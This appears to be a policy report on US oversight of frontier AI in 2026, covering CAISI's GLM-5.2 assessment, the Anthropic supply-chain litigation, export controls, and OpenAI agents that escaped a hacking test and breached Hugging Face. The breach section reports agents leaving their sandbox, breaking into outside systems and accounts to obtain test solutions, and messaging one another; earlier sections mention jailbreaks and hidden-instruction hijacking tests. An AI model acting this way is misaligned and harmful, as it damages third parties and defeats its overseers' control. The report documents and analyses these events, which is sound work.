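GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on the private PortBench. One possible reason is contamination, in which a model sees public tasks or their solutions in training and its score then overstates its ability. The two benchmarks also test different skills, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. But Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

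To combine many benchmarks into one score, the center uses item response theory, a method from school testing. The method treats each model as a student with an unknown ability θ and each task as an exam question with an unknown difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the observed results. For the overall ranking, those results came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

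On the resulting scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. The center compares the new model's score with those of older models. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. On hacking alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the gap was about four months.

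The evaluators also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the evaluators used public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require working attacks but don't state a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though the evaluators measured how willing and detailed the model was, not whether its answers were correct.

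In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that GLM-5.2 would read while working as an agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks took control of the model, but an automated system that searched for new attacks had more success. The center warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

The center ran the capability tests on the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, so the scores indicate the most the models could do. Members of the public would often get a refusal instead. None of the tests measured whether an agent with an ordinary task would try to leave its test environment. The hijacking test comes closest, but it involves an outside attacker, whereas in the Hugging Face case no person ordered the break-in. Officials could have learned from a high ExploitBench score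 that a model was able to break out, but not how likely it was to try.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the article names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and no written instruction is public.

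The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" to which numerous agencies contributed.

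The same sources described a dispute over who should do the work. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group a job the center was already doing. The Journal considered the order a win for Cairncross and Bessent. CISA, one of the three agencies that had to design the new scheme, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Security concerns and rivalry between offices could both have led to the instruction, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

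Objections came from Congress and from at least one developer. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which cites the Journal's article, calls the center's experts a trusted resource for American AI companies and praises the center for showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones. This praise appealed to the administration's own priorities, since the center's reports had been supplying evidence that the United States was ahead. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before the Journal's article appeared.

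The pause was not complete, since CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, approved this one report, or applied the instruction loosely. In late November, however, NIST's page for the center still showed that assessment as its news item. By then, a pause meant to last while the agencies set up the new testing scheme should have been over or nearly so, because their deadline for designing the scheme was 1 August.

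### Changes of director and the line of reporting

The center had trouble keeping a director before the pause. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher to lead it and then reversed the decision. Mitchell described this as a change of plan, while the Associated Press later reported that the director was hired and fired within days. The Pentagon was still treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk at the time. That may have made the choice awkward, but neither account establishes that it caused the reversal.

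Chris Fall took over later that month. When he presented the May agreements with developers, he said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*).

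NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for three weeks, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. Fall left the same week the White House learned of the Hugging Face break-in. There is no sign that the two events were connected, but the center had no permanent director when the president's advisers had most reason to ask for its opinion.

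White House officials had meanwhile gained a larger role in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports on a 12 October article in The Information, a technology news site. According to a senior Commerce official cited there, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, to co-manage the center about six months earlier, around April. If the official is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the center with Lutnick's consent when he told it to stop publishing.

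A White House official also told The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment on the plan.

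In an Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials who knew of the discussions said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but sent a statement about both Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from PCAST.

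The October and November accounts differ on how formal the new arrangement was and how many people it covered, but both describe the center's people as answering to the White House. Because one account comes from serving officials and the other from former officials, their agreement on this point is fairly credible, even without a public document.

Critics cited by the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or tone down the center's findings to please the AI industry. The story contains no example of an altered finding. The risk arises because Kratsios and Cairncross, who would receive the findings, help make the president's AI policy. A bad test result for an American model could reflect badly on that policy or on a company whose cooperation they need. If they also supervise the testers, they can decide which models to test and who sees the results. An informal arrangement adds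 to the problem because Congress and the public have no written rule to check it against.

Others told the Associated Press that putting the center closer to Trump could give it more influence and perhaps more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Even independent advice is of little use to a review if it never reaches the president's staff, and the White House may listen to testers it controls. But if a small center depends on the White House for its funding and standing, its staff also have more reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

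### Secrecy and the public record

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model found a flaw could help an attacker repeat the attack before anyone repairs it. Criminals could copy any published requests that get past a model's safeguards. Tests also lose their value once the tasks are public. And companies may be less willing to hand over unreleased models with the safeguards removed if they expect the government to publish the results.

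The published reports already addressed much of the concern about misuse. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores and describes methods, but it includes no attack code or list of the sensitive biology questions. ExploitBench uses flaws that have patches. PortBench stayed private, but the center still published the results. The concern is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold particular details, and perhaps to delay reports on models that aren't yet public, than to end the reports.

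CAISI's published evaluations also corrected developers' claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made a Chinese model look bad, and it described this safeguard to readers. A government tester with a mandate to promote American dominance especially needs such openness if anyone abroad is to believe its results.

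Outsiders can also compare public results. The British institute, UK AISI, tested GLM-5.2 too and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrower tasks. That agrees with the American result. If the two government laboratories shared their findings only in private, companies, Congress and independent researchers would have to trust the officials who summarized them.

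Less public information is available about the models that matter most to a review. As of late November, the center's page showed no assessment of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. If the center did examine them, outsiders could not tell what it had advised or whether anyone at the White House had followed the advice. Developers already know what their own models can do, and the president's advisers can ask for a classified briefing. Members of Congress, who were asking about the missing reports by August, have more trouble finding out whether the government's testers foresaw a danger.

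## Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI under existing powers

The Commerce Department's testing center can't order a developer to do anything, but two departments used stronger powers against Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, and in June the Commerce Department required it to get a license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. In July the White House reportedly began deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. These actions all came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't have caused them.

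### A contract dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic for up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out these events and treats nearly all as undisputed.

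On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

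Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic received the formal letters on 4 March.

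### What the two supply-chain laws allow

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that let agencies keep risky technology out of government systems. To use either one, an official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply-chain risk. The official must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Differences between the statutes determined where Anthropic had to sue and probably affected the results.

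| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of enactment | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect | Keeps a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems | Bars an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
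| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge struck down the designation on 27 August | Court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Under the 2010 law, the secretary must also tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Under the 2018 law, an agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but it may delay both if national security urgently requires it. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic before hearing its objections. It also banned other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic argued in court that these orders were contradictory, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

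Hegseth's announcement was broader than either designation. His order to military contractors would have covered a company that made boots for the army and used Claude only for payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the order and stopped defending it.

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court temporarily blocked both the designation under the 2010 law and Trump's wider ban. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government appealed, but the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal in April to wait for the result in Washington, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

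By contrast, the Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law at this early stage. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. After the ruling, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies, but the Pentagon could still exclude it.

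### Why the courts disagreed

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went against the government on nearly every point. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence instead.

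Michael had warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Judge Lin answered that many software suppliers could tamper with an update, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it.

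Lin also found evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory for the company and predicted that the government would appeal.

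Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relies on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Katsas wrote that these had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore couldn't be sure that the model would perform when needed.

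For this to count as a supply-chain risk, the majority had to decide that the 2018 law covers suppliers with no hostile intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, the company's motive is irrelevant. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, considers the result a threat to ordinary commercial contracts.

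Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

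The two rulings can partly coexist because the statutes use different words, and a company may be "any person" without being an "adversary". But the courts drew opposite constitutional conclusions from the same dispute. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the Washington majority saw a supplier losing business because it rejected a term its customer considered essential. They also disagreed about due process, which the majority thought the Pentagon had satisfied by promptly giving its reasons and then letting Anthropic contest them.

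Lin's ruling gives a fuller account of the incidents behind the Pentagon's doubts. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier questioning the use of Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

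The majority's concern about reliability was reasonable, because a commander cares whether a model refuses a lawful order, whatever its developer intended. But reliability alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon designated only Anthropic. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

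### The designation in late 2026

Michael wrote on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. This was a week after Lin's decision. Her ruling concerned the 2010 law, and the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, so the Pentagon was not necessarily defying her. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* notes that Michael posted his statement a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company.

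On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not yet answered on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The paper cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands unless the judges act.

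Its effects reach beyond the Pentagon's own computers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law covers only work for the agency, so a contractor could keep using Claude for other customers. But separating the two kinds of work can be expensive, and some companies may find it easier to drop Claude altogether.

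Other parts of the government had meanwhile resumed working with Anthropic. Axios reported that by early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models despite the designation. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was setting up procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA, like the NSA, had begun deploying it. No final version of the guidance appears to be public.

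Civilian agencies may not have needed the guidance, because the Pentagon's designation applied only to the Pentagon and its contractors. Trump's order of 27 February had stopped the civilian agencies, and Lin blocked that order a month later. The guidance would matter more for the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. Officials have not publicly explained how the NSA could use Mythos during the exclusion. Lin treated this continued cooperation as further evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

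### Export controls on two models in June

The June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unrelated to the Pentagon's contract. In the 12 June letter imposing them, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a license, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", so the restriction also applied to foreign users in the country.

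The letter restricted only foreigners' access. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

The power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick dated 18 June, described the step as a "significant new application" of that law to advanced AI. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, officials can notify a company that it needs a license if they see an unacceptable risk that a technology will reach a foreign military's intelligence services. Lutnick cited laws on this subject but did not explain in his letter why the two models posed such a risk.

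A company can apply for a license or appeal within the department. A lawsuit is harder to win than in a procurement case because Congress exempted most decisions under the export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic had used in California to challenge the designation as arbitrary. Anthropic could still have argued that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that case might have taken months while the models stayed offline.

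The reasons for the controls became public only through press reports. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported that the government had identified potential vulnerabilities that could let people misuse the models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had raised safety concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If both accounts are right, the government imposed the controls because of a weakness that someone might exploit, not because a model had already caused harm.

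The department lifted the controls in two stages. By 27 June Lutnick had exempted organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Everyone else still needed a license. According to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

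Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In a letter that Reuters saw, he listed promises from the company, including one to look for and address security risks without waiting to be asked.

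Technical improvements may have reduced the risk during those two weeks. But the government also obtained a commitment about releases that it could not have demanded under the June order's voluntary testing scheme. Anthropic made the commitment while its best models were offline, so it is hard to regard as entirely voluntary. There is no public sign that the department has reimposed the controls since June.

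### White House decisions on access in July

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had previously chosen the companies themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both lists now needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was "voluntary".

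On the available evidence, the White House was right about the law. The June order doesn't let officials impose a list of trusted partners. In late June, the Commerce Department used a binding list of approved organizations for Mythos 5, but that list lost its force when Lutnick withdrew the export controls. No public document gives another legal basis for the July decisions, and no public order restricted OpenAI's models the way the June letter restricted Anthropic's.

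CNBC's sources may also have been right about how the arrangement worked in practice. Officials could not have fined either company merely for giving a model to a partner the White House opposed, but they could have sent another export control letter. Anthropic had just seen how much damage such a letter could do. OpenAI had not received one, but it had the same reason to avoid one.

The July decisions therefore seem to have rested on the companies' consent, which they gave under the threat of stronger measures. This makes exclusion harder to contest for a company that wants access to a model. When the Commerce Department denies an export license, there is at least a formal decision to challenge. But a business that the White House quietly leaves off a partner list may never learn that officials were involved, and the developer can truthfully say that it made the final choice.

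### Procurement terms as a lever

The government can also influence AI companies through what it buys. It can choose one supplier over another without finding that either is dangerous, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick any AI vendor it liked. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The company has a legal claim mainly if officials break procurement rules or use a contract to punish it for something the Constitution protects, as Lin found they had done with Anthropic.

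Hegseth made the disputed terms standard policy before the conflict became public. In a 9 January memorandum, he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. A developer that wants to keep its own limits on military use must therefore give up the Pentagon as a customer or hope for an exception. The disputed restrictions were a developer's contractual safeguards, so the government was using its buying power to remove controls on AI.

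The government can also use procurement to push developers to meet safety, privacy and security standards. In May the White House cyber office was developing a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported in June that the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, was considering privacy and security standards for models that process government data. A developer could avoid either set of requirements by not selling to the government, but many large companies would probably prefer to meet one set of standards for all their customers.

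The supply-chain designation gave the government much more leverage than ending a single contract, because a designated company can also lose business with every contractor that works for the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that if the March restrictions came back, its revenue from defense contractors and related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

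Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes how the Pentagon abandoned its published strategy for negotiating over AI systems and turned to "threats and punitive measures". The article appeared after Lin's first ruling, when contractors had some reason to think that the courts would stop such measures. The D.C. Circuit's decision in September weakened that protection. If the decision stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its whole supply chain for refusing a contract term, provided that officials make the required findings.

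### The argument over case-by-case policy

Critics of these interventions object to the lack of stated rules as much as to the restrictions. Axios calls this a "shadow AI policy", in which officials make company-specific decisions outside the formal rulemaking process. That process normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final choice. Without it, companies have to follow personalities and politics as closely as they follow the law.

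Before 12 June, Anthropic could not have learned from any published standard that it needed a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. After 30 June, other developers still didn't know what kind of weakness would lead to a similar letter or what promises would get it withdrawn. They could reduce the risk by consulting officials before every important release, but this would give the government much of the influence of a licensing system without published criteria or appeals.

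Who is in charge also matters. Axios reported in June that the dispute over Anthropic's models had deepened the clash between Bessent and Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Lutnick, whom some colleagues had regarded as unreliable, gained influence from the dispute. A company trying to predict the next decision would have had to guess which of the three would make it.

Officials defended the results. One senior administration official said of Lutnick, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together to strengthen national security. A broader defense is that the danger arrived faster than any regulation could. OpenAI had matched Mythos within weeks, and Congress was making little progress on AI before the November elections. If an agency spent a year writing a rule,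 several new generations of models might come out before it finished.

This defense is fairly convincing for the export controls. Lutnick could impose them with a letter and withdraw them 18 days later, which would be almost impossible with a formal regulation. But a day or two of discussion with Anthropic first might have established that it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, and the department could then have chosen a narrower restriction. The later exemption for approved organizations suggests that one was available.

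The argument from urgency is much weaker for the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating with Anthropic after it had declared the company a threat. The dispute was about two contract terms that the sides had been discussing since the previous fall. Taking a few more weeks to hear Anthropic's objections would have done the military little harm and might have prevented some of the nine months of litigation that followed.

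The Commerce Department could also publish in advance the kinds of model and weakness that concern it, and what a developer must do to have a restriction lifted, while keeping the power to send a letter overnight. Some details would have to stay secret to avoid helping attackers, but a general standard would let companies prepare and make it easier for courts and Congress to tell whether officials were treating competitors alike.

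The uncertainty affects foreign customers too. In July 2025 Trump created a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems, with faster license reviews and help with financing. Eleven months later his administration cut off foreign access to two of the best American models without warning. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Axios that this showed the strategy behind the program was "no longer relevant to decision makers". At the G7 summit that week, leaders discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies, but they knew they could not easily do without the leading models.

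## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face and the White House briefing

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, officials were worried about how people might misuse them. In July they had to respond to models that had already broken into other companies' systems without being told to. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. On 23 July an unnamed official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had been briefed on it, and on 29 July Trump said he was looking at controls. OpenAI and Hugging Face have described the breach in great detail, but nobody has published an account of the briefing.

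### What the models did

Two OpenAI models attacked real computer systems while the company was measuring how well its models could carry out such attacks. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model it sells to the public, and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. For the test, the company had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

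The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to find software flaws and build attacks that use them. The models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and inferred that the solutions might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. They broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

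In a technical timeline published on 28 July, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. The count covers the period from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of more than 160 actions an hour for four and a half days. The count includes only actions that investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher.

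The 17,600 actions were small steps in the intrusion, not separate attacks, and Hugging Face sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Mitchell therefore exaggerated in writing that the model had conducted "more than 17,000 cyberattacks". The agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that they were already running commands on an outside machine on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July.

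In August, OpenAI published a technical report with more detail on the damage. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for its live systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Tampering could have been more serious than the theft because other developers download those files and build on them.

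On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the remaining two. The August report adds that an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack from it. Modal said its own platform remained secure.

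OpenAI also found that its models had gone beyond their limits in other tests and entered a few accounts. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that, during its own tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) describes those cases and another at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. None of these other cases was public when Kratsios received his briefing.

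### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, flagged the activity, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, the earliest documented notice to any public authority. Hugging Face did not name the agencies, and whether they told the White House is not publicly known.

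According to the August report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research network, an attack the company says was separate from the one on Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the agents, the two companies compared the stolen login details and OpenAI realized that its models were probably responsible. OpenAI's statement on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally" could therefore give the mistaken impression that both companies caught the attack as it happened.

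OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were passing messages to one another, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of a system in the research network, and later established that its own agents had done it. It made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the public internet again the next day.

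An incident notification rule that covered only harm to outsiders could hardly have led OpenAI to report before 20 July, because the company did not yet know that its models had harmed anyone. If the rule had also covered serious near misses, the events of 5 July might have led to a report three days before the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's staff would still have had to recognize the seriousness of those events, and the company acknowledged that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

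### From the breach to the president

The White House and the president reacted quickly once OpenAI came forward. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | First recovered action by the agents | – |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 4 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown agent | 3 |
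| 20 | OpenAI links its models to the attack | 4 |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | 1 |
| 23 | Reuters reports that Kratsios has received a briefing | 2 |
| 29 | Trump says "We're looking at controls" | 6 |

Trump made his remark 20 days after the first recovered action and eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. The timing fits the idea that the breach led to both the briefing and the remark. The link to the briefing is nearly certain, because the official named OpenAI's disclosure as the subject of the briefing. The link to the remark is also strong but less interesting, because Trump was answering a reporter's question about the breach and might not have mentioned controls that day otherwise.

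### What is known about the Kratsios briefing

Everything public about the briefing comes from one unnamed White House official who spoke to Reuters on Thursday, 23 July. *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026) reported it in a few lines. A longer Reuters article that day said that the briefing concerned "OpenAI's disclosure" and that Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation. Fox Business and other outlets repeated the statement and credited Reuters, so their stories don't confirm it independently. The claim is plausible, since it would be strange if nobody had told him about such a prominent incident. But the official did not say what Kratsios was told or what he planned to do.

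The date of the briefing is also missing, but it must fall within a window of about three days. OpenAI could not have told anyone of its role before it found the connection on 20 July, and the official spoke on 23 July. Kratsios was most likely briefed after OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. If so, he may have learned little that wasn't already public.

Kratsios appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 July, in the middle of this period. His written testimony, *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (Kratsios, 2026), discussed research funding and the use of AI in science but did not mention the breach. This doesn't show that he was unaware of it. The hearing was about research priorities for the 2027 budget, and he may have prepared most of the statement before OpenAI's announcement.

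Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised the breach during the questions, saying that the "loss of control at OpenAI" underscored the urgency of the Commerce Department's testing center. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios agreed the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year, ten times its budget. He had already proposed that sum a month earlier, so the breach gave him another argument for it. Kratsios said the center needed more money because it is hard to hire experts whom private companies pay much more.

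No public source identifies who briefed Kratsios. OpenAI's staff could have called him, or his own staff could have summarized the company's blog post. The testing center, the national cyber director's office or an intelligence agency could also have done it. Unlike a summary of the blog post, a call from OpenAI would have let Kratsios ask about things the company had not published.

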